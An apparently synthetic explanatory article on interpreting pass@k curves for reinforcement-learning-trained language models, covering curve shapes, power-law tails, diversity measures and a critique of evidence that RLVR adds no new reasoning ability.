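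Pass@1 also limits the slope. A model with a pass@1 of 95% can gain at most 4.75 percentage points from a second attempt, and at most 5 from any number of attempts.

Spreading success rates further apart across problems lowers pass@k even when their average stays the same, as Yang proves for every k of 2 or more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems per attempt, and training raises one chance to 2% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 is still 1%, but average pass@256 drops from 92% to 50%, because the first problem's pass@256 rises only to 99% while the second's falls to zero.

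### One hundred problems, three models

Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base model solves 40 of them with p = 0.5, another 40 with p = 0.02, and never solves the last 20. One training run produces model X, which solves 60 problems with p = 0.9, 10 with p = 0.1, and never solves the other 30. Another produces model Y, which solves the base model's 80 solvable problems with p = 0.9 and never solves the other 20.

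| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.8% | 31.6% | 40.6% | 51.0% | 69.0% | 79.8% |
| X | 55.0% | 61.3% | 63.4% | 68.1% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Y | 72.0% | 79.2% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

A flat curve doesn't by itself show that training has narrowed the model's search. Between k = 16 and k = 256, the base model gains 29 points, X gains two and Y gains none. X levels off at 70% while the base model approaches 80%, so X can no longer solve at least ten problems that the base model can, and the base model overtakes it at k = 69. Y's curve is flatter than X's, but it levels off at 80%, the base model's own limit, and is above the base model's curve at every k in the table, so Y has lost no coverage.

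Telling X from Y requires comparing their pass@k with the base model's at a k large enough that the base model's curve has nearly stopped rising. A plot that ended at k = 64 would show X still ahead by a point and miss its loss at larger k.

The start of a curve is a poor guide to its end. A model that solves about 43% of the problems with a success rate of about 0.48 per attempt, and never solves the rest, has the same pass@1 and pass@2 as the base model in the table. But its curve levels off at about 43%, while the base model's levels off at 80%.

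In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove that pass@k is at most 1 − ((1 − m)² + Var(p))^(k/2). This bound falls as Var(p) rises, and they use it to explain why pass@k dropped when they fine-tuned small models on worked solutions. The bound is exact at k = 2, but at k = 256 it is practically 100% for model X, whose actual pass@256 is 70%. At large k, then, a rise in variance can't by itself explain a drop in pass@k.

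### Mastery, loss or a ceiling

A curve can go flat after training for three reasons, which can occur together. The model may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. Its success rate on other problems it used to solve occasionally may have dropped to near zero. The remaining problems may also have been out of reach before training, because they are too hard, have a wrong reference answer or need more tokens than the limit allows. Models X and Y both became reliable on some problems, but X lost the ability to solve others, while the problems Y still fails were already out of reach.

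*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports a case where a flatter curve does reflect a loss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems and tested on two other benchmarks. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The rise from k = 1 to k = 256 shrank by 5.0 points, and the fall in pass@256 accounts for 4.6 of them.

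The same paper explains why gains and losses have unequal effects at large k. A small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase, and this factor is practically zero once p is well above 1/k. Raising a problem's p from 0.125 to 0.9 therefore adds almost nothing to its pass@256, but a drop in p from 0.02 to zero reduces its pass@256 from about 0.99 to zero.

The paper treats any problem with one success in eight training attempts as already solved for k = 256. This is usually right, but the success can be luck. For example, a problem with p = 0.005 has a 4% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only 72%.

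A flat stretch may also come from a gap between easy and very hard problems. If a model solves half of the problems on a test with p = 0.5 and the other half with p = 0.0001, its curve rises by only 1.4 points between k = 8 and k = 256, but reaches 82% by k = 10,000.

*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) reports a plateau in proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Doubling the budget from 32 to 64 attempts produced no new proofs, which the paper interprets as mode collapse, meaning that the model keeps repeating a narrow set of strategies. The plateau alone doesn't establish this, because low success rates could also explain it. If ten of the unsolved theorems each had a 1% success rate per attempt, the chance of no new proof in 32 further attempts at each would be about 4%. At a success rate of 0.1%, it would be about 73%, even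 if the attempts were varied.

A further experiment supports the paper's interpretation better. When guided by proof skeletons, the prover kept finding new proofs at each budget, so it could prove some of the theorems that ordinary sampling had left unproved when it plateaued.

### A flat curve that is higher throughout

In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also diagnosed mode collapse from flat curves, but their curves suggest mastery. They trained a 107-million-parameter model from scratch on synthetic stories about people, their relatives and their possessions. They then applied GRPO with 15 selections of training problems, which they call recipes.

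In the analogy tasks, the model reads a story showing how two people are related and has to find the person who is related to someone else in the same way. An attempt counted as correct only if both the answer and the written steps matched the reference, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain much of the score.

On these tasks, the starting model's pass@k climbed from about 10% at k = 1 to about 65% at k = 128, while almost all the trained models stayed near 85% at every k. Zhu and colleagues call this flatness "the canonical signature of mode collapse". Yet the trained models' curves are about 75 points above the starting model's at k = 1 and about 20 points above it at k = 128. The trained models solve roughly 85% of the problems almost every time and the other 15% almost never. Even if the starting model could solve all of that 15% within 128 attempts, training would have added more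 solvable problems than it removed.

The label doesn't fit the paper's own definition either. An appendix defines mode collapse as a gain in pass@1 with a near-zero or negative gain in pass@128, but here the gain in pass@128 is 20 points. The inductive tasks, in which the model infers a rule about family relations from examples, seem to fit the definition better, because the starting model's curve climbs steeply and approaches the trained models' curves by k = 128. But the paper counts these tasks among those with healthy growth.

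One recipe, which used only the longest chains of events in the most cluttered stories, produced a curve that rose from about 55% with one attempt to about 85% with 128. Zhu and colleagues present the resulting model as the only one that escaped collapse. It solves about as many problems in 128 attempts as the models with flat curves, but its single-attempt score is 30 points lower.

The trained models may still have lost variety, but these curves can't show it. For each analogy problem, the scoring accepts only one relation and one person, so a perfect model would produce a flat line at 100%. The results also come from a single training run per recipe, and Zhu and colleagues checked the pattern at large k only in their 107-million-parameter model.

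### What a steep curve may mean

A problem with a success rate of p = 0.05 per attempt has a pass@16 of 56% and a pass@64 of 96%. The curve is the same whether the model finds a sound argument once in 20 attempts, guesses among 20 equally plausible answers, or reasons correctly much more often but rarely puts the answer in a form the verifier can parse.

The guessing case is realistic for tests with few possible answers. Dragoi and colleagues used a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Their base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved all of them when given 8,192 attempts. Blind guessing among 30 values would score 3% at k = 1 and 89% at k = 64.

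A curve can also be steep because the model often fails to finish its answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B runs into the token limit in 78% of its attempts overall. Suppose a model did so at that rate on every problem, but always answered correctly when it finished. Its pass@1 would be 22% and its pass@16 would be 98%. Training it to finish its answers would flatten the curve without changing how it reasons.

Varied answers can produce a steep curve too. Suppose a model has three candidate answers to every problem and gives them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The most likely answer is correct on 50% of the problems, the second on 30% and the third on 20%. Pass@1 is then 38% and pass@10 is 97%. If training makes the model always give its most likely answer, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@10 falls to the same value.

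Dang and colleagues observed this kind of change when they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They drew 100 attempts at each test problem and found that, as fine-tuning went on, each problem's success rate tended to move towards zero or one. The attempts at each problem also became more alike in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and meaning. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 made the success rates less extreme but lowered the average success rate. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs under RLVR.

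Identifying which cause explains a curve's slope requires examining the attempts themselves. A more lenient parser reveals formatting failures, the cut-off rate shows whether the model stops before the length limit, and a tally of final answers shows whether it spreads its attempts over many candidates. Distinguishing a rare sound argument from a lucky guess requires checking the written reasoning.

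### Linear and logarithmic axes

The same curve can look steep or flat depending on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a linear axis from 1 to 256, model X's curve makes almost its whole rise in the first 6% of the width, so it looks like a vertical line followed by a horizontal one. The base model's curve also seems to flatten early, since one more attempt adds 0.2 points at k = 64, compared with 10.8 at k = 1. But at k = 64 it still has almost 11 points left to rise.

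Most papers plot k on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width, so the slope shows how much pass@k rises per doubling.

| Gain in points | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | 16 to 32 | 32 to 64 | 64 to 128 | 128 to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.8 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| X | 6.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Y | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

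The base model's gains peak twice as k increases, first for the 40 problems with p = 0.5 and again for the 40 with p = 0.02. On a logarithmic axis, every hard problem contributes the same S-shaped rise, centred near k = 0.7/p. The slope is therefore a blurred histogram of the success rates, with easy problems on the left and hard ones on the right. The blur is considerable because k must increase about 22-fold to raise a single problem's chance of being solved from 10% to 90%.

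A logarithmic axis gives every doubling of k the same width, regardless of how many attempts it adds. The base model's gain of 10.0 points between k = 32 and k = 64 therefore looks about as good as its 10.8 points between k = 1 and k = 2, but it takes 32 extra attempts per problem instead of one. A linear axis suits someone deciding how many attempts to run. A logarithmic axis is better for seeing whether a model has problems it solves only rarely.

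### The power-law tail

Many measured curves keep rising slowly as k grows. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. But in several studies of repeated sampling, the average failure rate across problems fell much more slowly, as a power of k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute this slower decline to the number of very hard problems.

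Suppose that near zero the density of success rates is proportional to p^(a−1), where a is a positive constant. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is tiny unless p is below roughly 1/k. The problems still unsolved after k attempts are therefore mostly those with success rates below 1/k, and their share of the test is proportional to k^(−a). More exactly, if the density is C·p^(a−1), the failure rate approaches

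C · Γ(a) · k^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if failures follow a power law with exponent a, the density near zero must have this form. They state both results for the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is almost equal to the failure rate once pass@k is close to 100%.

The simplest case is a = 1, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The failure rate is then exactly 1/(k+1), which is 50% at k = 1, 9% at k = 10 and 1% at k = 99. When a is smaller, more problems are very hard and the failure rate falls more slowly. To halve the failure rate, a model needs twice as many attempts if a = 1, four times as many if a = 0.5 and 16 times as many if a = 0.25.

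On a log-log plot of the failure rate (1 − pass@k) against k, a power law is a straight line with slope −a. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the curve levels off at their share of the test, which is 20% for the base model in the example. If the model can solve all of them and there is no long tail of hard ones, the curve bends downwards.

Hughes and colleagues (2024) had observed such a downward bend when they repeatedly tried to make language models comply with harmful requests. For most models, failures followed a power law, but for Llama 3 8B they fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explained that this happened because all 159 requests to Llama 3 8B succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no tail of very hard requests.

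Yang proves that training changes the exponent from a to a/β if it turns every small success rate p into roughly a constant times p^β. With β = 2, hard problems become much harder, and an exponent of 0.5 becomes 0.25. Halving the failure rate then takes 16 times as many attempts instead of four, so the trained model must eventually fall behind the original as k grows, even if it is far ahead at k = 1. In real models, however, Yang found that problems with the same success rate before training often had very different ones afterwards. No single β describes such a change, so the formula is best used to understand how a tail can get heavier.

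The exponent also does not show why the hard problems are hard. Rare sound solutions and lucky guesses affect the tail in the same way if their success rates have the same distribution.

### Measuring variety directly

Pass@k does not measure how much a model's attempts differ, so researchers have to measure variety separately. Common measures are entropy, the number of distinct answers and the number of distinct correct solutions.

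Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 school mathematics problems using either GRPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model draws eight attempts at each problem and learns to imitate the shortest correct one. They repeated each training run three times and tested the results on 100 new problems.

| Measure | GRPO | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
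|---|---|---|
| Change in entropy per token | −0.055 | +0.028 |
| Change in distinct answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| pass@8 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |

Fine-tuning increased variety and GRPO reduced it, but the two models hardly differed in pass@8 and pass@32. From k = 1 to k = 8, the fine-tuned model gained 34 points and the GRPO model gained 28, so the more varied model did have the steeper curve. But nearly all of that difference comes from the fine-tuned model's lower pass@1. Its extra variety didn't noticeably increase the number of problems it solved, although with only 100 test problems the experiment could have missed a difference of two or three points.

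The count of distinct answers can also be misleading. Each of these problems has one correct answer, so a model that makes more mistakes will tend to give more distinct answers. When Rath and colleagues compared only the wrong answers, most of the gap disappeared. Their best evidence comes from the correct solutions, where the share of three-word sequences that were distinct was 15% lower for GRPO.

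Wording is only a rough guide to whether two solutions really differ. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoided this problem by using tasks with many valid solutions and a verifier that identifies which one the model found. In one task, the model colours the points of a graph under given constraints. They measured variety as the chance that two correct attempts at the same problem use different solutions:

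1 − Σ q²

where q is the share of correct attempts that use a given solution, and the sum runs over all solutions. The value is zero if the model always repeats one solution and 5/6 if it uses six equally often.

Unlike a count of distinct solutions, this measure doesn't rise just because the model is right more often. Suppose a model spreads its correct attempts evenly over six solutions. In eight attempts, it finds 0.8 distinct solutions on average if each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, and 4.4 if the chance is 90%, but the measure is 5/6 in both cases. However, it is undefined for a problem the model never solves.

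OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made eight attempts at each of 128 graph-colouring problems, and all 1,024 were correct. Its pass@k curve is therefore flat at 100%, a clear case of mastery. But the eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 distinct colourings on average, and much weaker Qwen2.5 models produced more varied correct solutions. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR algorithms on five kinds of task, variety fell in 14 of the 15 combinations, even as accuracy held steady or improved.

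Entropy takes less compute to measure than pass@k, but a model can have high entropy because it spreads probability over many bad continuations. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) compared base models pretrained to have higher or lower entropy. The high-entropy models did not have better pass@k curves, and the models trained for precision did best in mathematics and programming.

Ordinary mathematics problems have no verifier that can tell solutions apart, so researchers approximate how different the solutions are. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how little the wording of attempts overlapped and what share of the formulas in each attempt appeared in none of the others. They rewarded correct attempts that differed more on these measures, but used pass@k to judge whether exploration had improved. Their largest gain was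 6.7 points at k = 32 on AIME25, which amounts to two of the test's 30 problems.

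## Comparing a trained model with its base model

Researchers plot the pass@k curves of a trained model and its base model on the same problems to tell whether training has widened or narrowed the model's search. Later comparisons follow the one Yue and colleagues published in April 2025. Their evidence that RLVR raises the probability of solutions the base model can already produce is much stronger than their evidence that it adds no new ones.

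### The experiments

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mostly used models that other groups had trained and released. The base models were LLaMA-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. SimpleRL-Zoo had applied GRPO directly to each of them, using problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) and rewarding only a correct final answer, not good formatting. The two models in each pair differ only in the reinforcement learning, so any real difference between their curves must come from that training.

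The study tested each pair on six sets of problems, from GSM8K to the AIME24 competition. Both models in a pair had the same prompt without worked examples, a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 16,384 tokens.

The trained models scored higher at k = 1. In every model family and on every benchmark, the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, and then moved ahead. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B, a model from a different training project, initially led its base model by roughly 30 points on AIME24, but lost that lead as k grew.

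The programming comparison used more problems, the 880 in LiveCodeBench. The trained model, CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B, had 832 steps of reinforcement learning on 12,000 programming problems. Its base model had already been instruction-tuned, because reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model tends to be unstable for code. Training raised pass@1 from 23.8% to 28.1%. With 128 attempts, however, the base model solved about 50% of the problems and the trained model 42.8%, a difference of about 60 problems. The base model's curve was still climbing steeply at k = 128, while the trained model's had begun to level off. Lucky guesses can't explain much of the base model's lead, since a program has to pass every unit test.

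To study visual reasoning, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems with pictures. They removed the multiple-choice questions, whose answers a model can guess, and kept 460 problems from one set and 114 from the other. The pass@k curves followed the same pattern.

Other groups have also found that reinforcement learning does not raise pass@k at large k. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on MATH and found that accuracy rose but pass@256 did not. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) extended the comparison to 8,192 attempts per problem on AIME24, where the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems (93.3%) and the trained model, ProRL, solved 25 (83.3%).

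### Problems and answers the base model already had

Two models can have the same pass@k and solve different problems, so Yue and colleagues also compared histograms of the success rates on individual problems before and after training. The base models solved many problems with success rates between 0 and 0.9, and training moved many of these into the range from 0.9 to 1. In a conference talk about the paper, they added that the trained model still failed on the problems where the base model's success rate was zero. The histograms show that the gain in pass@1 came mostly from problems that the base model could already solve some of the time. They can't show which problems moved, because a histogram looks the same if one problem's success rate drops to zero and another's rises from zero to take its place.

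Lists of solved problems show whether the trained model solved any that its base model missed. On AIME24, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems, all of which were among the 23 its base model solved. In a sample from LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed. This is the study's most direct evidence that training added few solvable problems, but the data are limited. The base model left only seven AIME24 problems unsolved, so the trained model could show a gain only on those seven. Some overlap is also likely whatever the effect of training, because easy problems are easy for both models.

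A trained model might still solve the same problems by new methods. To test this, Yue and colleagues measured how surprising the trained model's answers were to the base model. They used perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token | problem and earlier tokens))

where P is the base model's probability for each token and the sum runs over the answer. A perplexity of 1 means that the base model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 2 means that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

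Yue and colleagues sampled 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the trained model for each of two AIME24 problems. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers matched the lower part of the range for its own answers. From this, they inferred that the base model was already likely to produce such answers, and that the trained model's reasoning paths all existed in the base model.

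Two problems are too few to support a claim about all reasoning paths. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can fail to reveal a single step that the base model would almost never take. If an answer has 500 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.9, its perplexity is 1.11. If one of those tokens is instead a decisive step with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.14. Repeating parts of the question also lowers perplexity, since copied text is easy to predict. For these two problems, the test does rule out the possibility that training taught the model to write in a way wholly foreign to its base model.

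An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the two models' correct answers differ in quality. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on up to eight correct answers per training problem, taken from either its own attempts or those of the RLVR-trained model.

| Model | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Base, fine-tuned on its own correct answers | 74.7% | 63.4% |
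| Base, fine-tuned on the trained model's correct answers | 80.5% | 74.2% |
| RLVR-trained | 80.9% | 74.8% |

The base model learned almost nothing general from its own correct answers, but learning from the trained model's answers brought it level with RLVR. Kim and colleagues conclude that training produced good answers that were absent from the base model's output. The experiment doesn't establish that they were absent, because eight answers per problem are a small sample and the base model may produce equally good ones rarely. It does show that RLVR did more than make the base model's typical correct answers more frequent. The better answers weren't noticeably longer, and they contained no more words that usually signal reflection, such as "wait" or "alternatively".

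### Longer training and other algorithms

The released models differ in how their developers trained them, so Yue and colleagues also ran their own experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on another 821 problems from the same set and on MATH500. The table shows how the results changed during one GRPO run.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 / pass@256 | Omni-MATH test: pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 / pass@256 |
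|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Because all these results come from the same run, differences between training recipes can't explain the decline. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Yue and colleagues suspect overfitting, since most of the later gain in pass@1 was confined to the training problems. This run lost coverage as it went on, but some of that loss may come from training too long on 2,000 problems.

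They also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, using what they call the sampling efficiency gap:

gap = the base model's pass@256 − the trained model's pass@1

One way to compare the two models is to treat the base model's coverage (its pass@k) as a ceiling and measure how close the trained model's pass@1 comes to it, with a smaller gap being better.

| Algorithm | Omni-MATH test: pass@1 | pass@256 | Gap | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 | Gap |
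|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 58.9 | 34.5% | 96.2% | 61.7 |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 44.0 | 74.4% | 97.2% | 21.8 |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 42.3 | 75.2% | 97.2% | 21.0 |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 45.3 | 73.5% | 96.6% | 22.7 |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 41.0 | 75.0% | 97.4% | 21.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 41.1 | 75.4% | 96.8% | 20.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 42.6 | 75.6% | 96.4% | 20.6 |

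The paper's text puts the gap on the Omni-MATH test at 42.6 to 43.9 points, but the scores in its table give 41.0 to 45.3. The algorithms are close together on either range, which supports the view that the choice of algorithm matters little in this setting. Yue and colleagues also conclude that all six are far from optimal, but the comparison is weaker evidence of how much room for improvement is left. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test, since the same models have a gap of about 21 points on MATH500. A larger k would also widen the gap without any change in the trained model. Finally, using this ceiling to measure room for improvement assumes that training could turn every problem solved once in 256 attempts into one solved every time, including any that the base model solved by luck.

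The same table doesn't fully support the paper's main finding, that base models always do better at large k, unless large means more than 256. On MATH500, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256. On the Omni-MATH test, three were ahead and three behind. Most of these differences are tiny (0.1 points on the Omni-MATH test is one problem).

Yue and colleagues varied other settings to see whether one of them had caused the narrowing. When they raised the number of attempts per problem during training from eight to 32, the model had a higher pass@128, perhaps because larger groups contain more rare successes. But they could run only 220 steps with 32 attempts, and pass@1 had not yet caught up. Their long run lost coverage of the Omni-MATH problems with every further 150 steps, so the shorter training could explain some or all of the gain in pass@128.

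They also tested a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its base model's probabilities. This test can help show whether coverage falls because training moves the model too far. It is less useful as a test of exploration, because the penalty would tend to preserve the base model's coverage even if the model discovered nothing. Their comparison at a raised temperature showed that low entropy at test time explains only part of the lost coverage.

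### The distilled model

Yue and colleagues included a distilled model to check that some kind of training can raise pass@k at large k, because if none could, these results would tell us little about RLVR. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Its curve stayed well above the base model's at every k they plotted, while the curve of Oat-Zero, trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning, did not. Pass@k can therefore detect a gain in coverage, at least when the gain is large.

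They took the contrast to mean that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns and RLVR doesn't. A teacher's answers contain both its way of reasoning and its knowledge, and Kim and colleagues separated the two. They distilled their own model using only problems that the base model could already solve. Its accuracy improved a great deal, but its coverage did not, and it became worse at the hardest problems, much as RLVR-trained models do. DeepSeek's distilled model, which reportedly learned from 800,000 of the teacher's answers, improved in both accuracy and coverage.

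Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to new knowledge. They call the comparison with RLVR "apples-to-oranges" because RLVR learns only from the model's own attempts. The two distilled models also differ in the amount and variety of their training data, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of knowledge. It still weakens the idea that a better way of reasoning is enough to raise coverage.

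### Where the curves cross

In online discussions soon after the paper came out, readers argued about what determines the k at which the curves cross. Some extended the plotted MATH500 curves by eye and estimated that they cross between 512 and 1,024 attempts for several of the trained models, which is beyond the range of the data.

One reader used addition to show how much the crossing point of the two curves depends on the task. Suppose a base model has a 35% chance of adding any two five-digit numbers correctly, while the trained model always gets 99.98% of sums right and always fails on the rest. The base model's pass@k overtakes the trained model's at k = 20. If the same models must instead get ten such sums right in one attempt, the base model succeeds about 0.003% of the time and the trained model 99.8%, and the curves cross at about k = 225,000. The crossing point therefore doesn't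 by itself show how much training achieved or whether it taught the model anything new.

Others suggested that the curves cross at a nearly fixed point for each task, and that the pass@k value there limits how high reinforcement learning can push pass@1. For a single pair of curves, the limit holds by definition, because a trained model's pass@1 can't exceed its own pass@k at the crossing. That value would limit further training only if the crossing never moved to a higher pass@k.

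In the long GRPO run, the point where the trained and base models' pass@k curves cross seems to have moved to a smaller k, and so to a lower pass@k. On MATH500 at k = 256, the trained model was one point (five problems) ahead of the base model after 150 steps and 0.8 points (four problems) behind after 450. One run can't show that a better training method would move the crossing in the same direction.

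### From a crossover to a claim about ability

The argument from these curves to the claim that RLVR doesn't add reasoning ability has several steps:

1. The trained model has a higher pass@k than its base model at small k.
2. The base model catches up or overtakes it at large k.
3. Nearly all the problems that the trained model solves are ones that the base model also solves.
4. Coverage at a k such as 256 stands for everything within a model's reach. *The data do not secure this.*
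5. If the base model produces a solution at some rate, however low, it already had the ability. *The data do not secure this.*
6. So these training runs made existing abilities more reliable and added none.
7. These runs stand for reinforcement learning in general. *The data do not secure this.*
8. So RLVR does not add reasoning ability.

The first step is well supported. The second holds for most of the pairs, although a later statistical audit found that some of the visible crossings are unreliable. The evidence for the third comes from small sets of problems. Yue and colleagues also read some of the hardest solutions by hand to check that the base models hadn't guessed.

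Coverage at k = 256 is a poor measure of which problems a model can solve at all, because a model that rarely solves a problem may fail all 256 attempts. Kim and colleagues calculate that after 256 failures in 256 attempts, we can say with 95% confidence only that the model's success rate is below about 1.2%. For example, AceReason-Nemotron's developers had reported that the model, which was trained by reinforcement learning, solved four AIME24 problems that its base model failed in all 64 attempts, so these looked like new abilities. Yue and colleagues gave the base model more attempts and report on their project page that it solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120.

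Critics have objected that with enough attempts even random typing would produce a correct answer. Yue and colleagues reply that the size of the probability matters. An answer that the base model finds once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts might turn up within millions of training samples, but one that it finds once in ten billion almost certainly won't. This defence is reasonable, but it means that whether a problem is within the base model's reach depends on the number of attempts allowed. Anyone who claims that training added nothing should therefore state that number.

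A fall in coverage can also hide gains on some problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports that pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when training updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Some new problems may therefore have become solvable despite the net loss that Yue and colleagues measured.

### When reliability counts as ability

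Whether a rare success counts as an ability is partly a matter of definition. If training raises a problem's success rate from 0.001 to 0.9, the average number of attempts per success falls from 1,000 to about 1.1. Someone who can't check the answers could use the trained model on that problem but not the base model. *The Invisible Leash* gives a real example of a large gain within the base model's reach. On hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL succeeded in 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for its base model.

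Yue and colleagues accept that such gains are useful in practice and that reinforcement learning is meant to turn pass@k into pass@1. They were surprised that it did so little else, unlike reinforcement learning in games such as Go.

Pass@k curves don't consistently distinguish reliability from discovery. If the base model's success rate on a problem is 0.001, it has only a 23% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. Making that solution reliable would raise pass@256 on the problem by 77 points, which a reader might mistake for wider search. If the base model's success rate were 0.02, its pass@256 would already be above 99%, and making the solution reliable would look like pure sharpening. The two cases differ only in whether the base model's success rate was below about 1/k.

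The distinction is even harder to draw for long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success shrinks exponentially as a chain of reasoning gets longer. If a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the task 82% of the time. The base model could already do every step, yet the trained model would have the higher pass@k at every k that is practical to test. The paper concludes that practising solvable problems in this way can enable a model to solve problems that were previously out of reach.

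Some of the paper's early readers thought this argument was strong enough to justify disregarding the crossover results. Others replied that gains from compounding reliability must also run out, once every step is reliable and the remaining tasks need a step that the model doesn't have. Both positions are consistent with the curves. The losses at large k show that compounding reliability didn't outweigh the narrowing on these benchmarks, but most of the benchmarks consist of short mathematics problems, where compounding would have the least effect.

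### How far the result generalizes

Most of the study's evidence comes from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained on a few thousand mathematics or programming problems. More compute, harder training problems or much longer training might give a different result. On their project page, Yue and colleagues say they did not claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base, and that larger models and more data might change the result.

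Their conclusion is often repeated without that qualification. The NeurIPS 2025 selection committee, which named the paper a runner-up for the best-paper award, wrote that RLVR "optimizes within, rather than beyond, the base distribution". In their talk at the conference, Yue and colleagues limited the claim to current RLVR "in the open-source community". They also reported that the pattern held in a preliminary test of Magistral-Medium, a near-frontier model trained purely by RLVR. This test extends the evidence to a stronger model but doesn't cover other training methods.

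## Testing whether two curves really cross

Plotted pass@k curves are estimates, so two of them can cross by chance even if the true curves never do. The risk is greatest at large k, where a trained model and its base model are often only a point or two apart. In September 2026 Yang published a statistical test for crossings and applied it to public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence.

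### Why separate error bars are not enough

A common way to show uncertainty is to draw an error bar around each curve at each k and see where the bars stop overlapping. This can't establish a crossing, which requires the trained model both to lead at some small k and to trail at a larger one. The usual 5% risk of error applies only at a single k, and the risk of finding a gap by chance grows when a reader searches 128 values. Counting the points where the base model is ahead doesn't help either, because neighbouring estimates come from the same attempts and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

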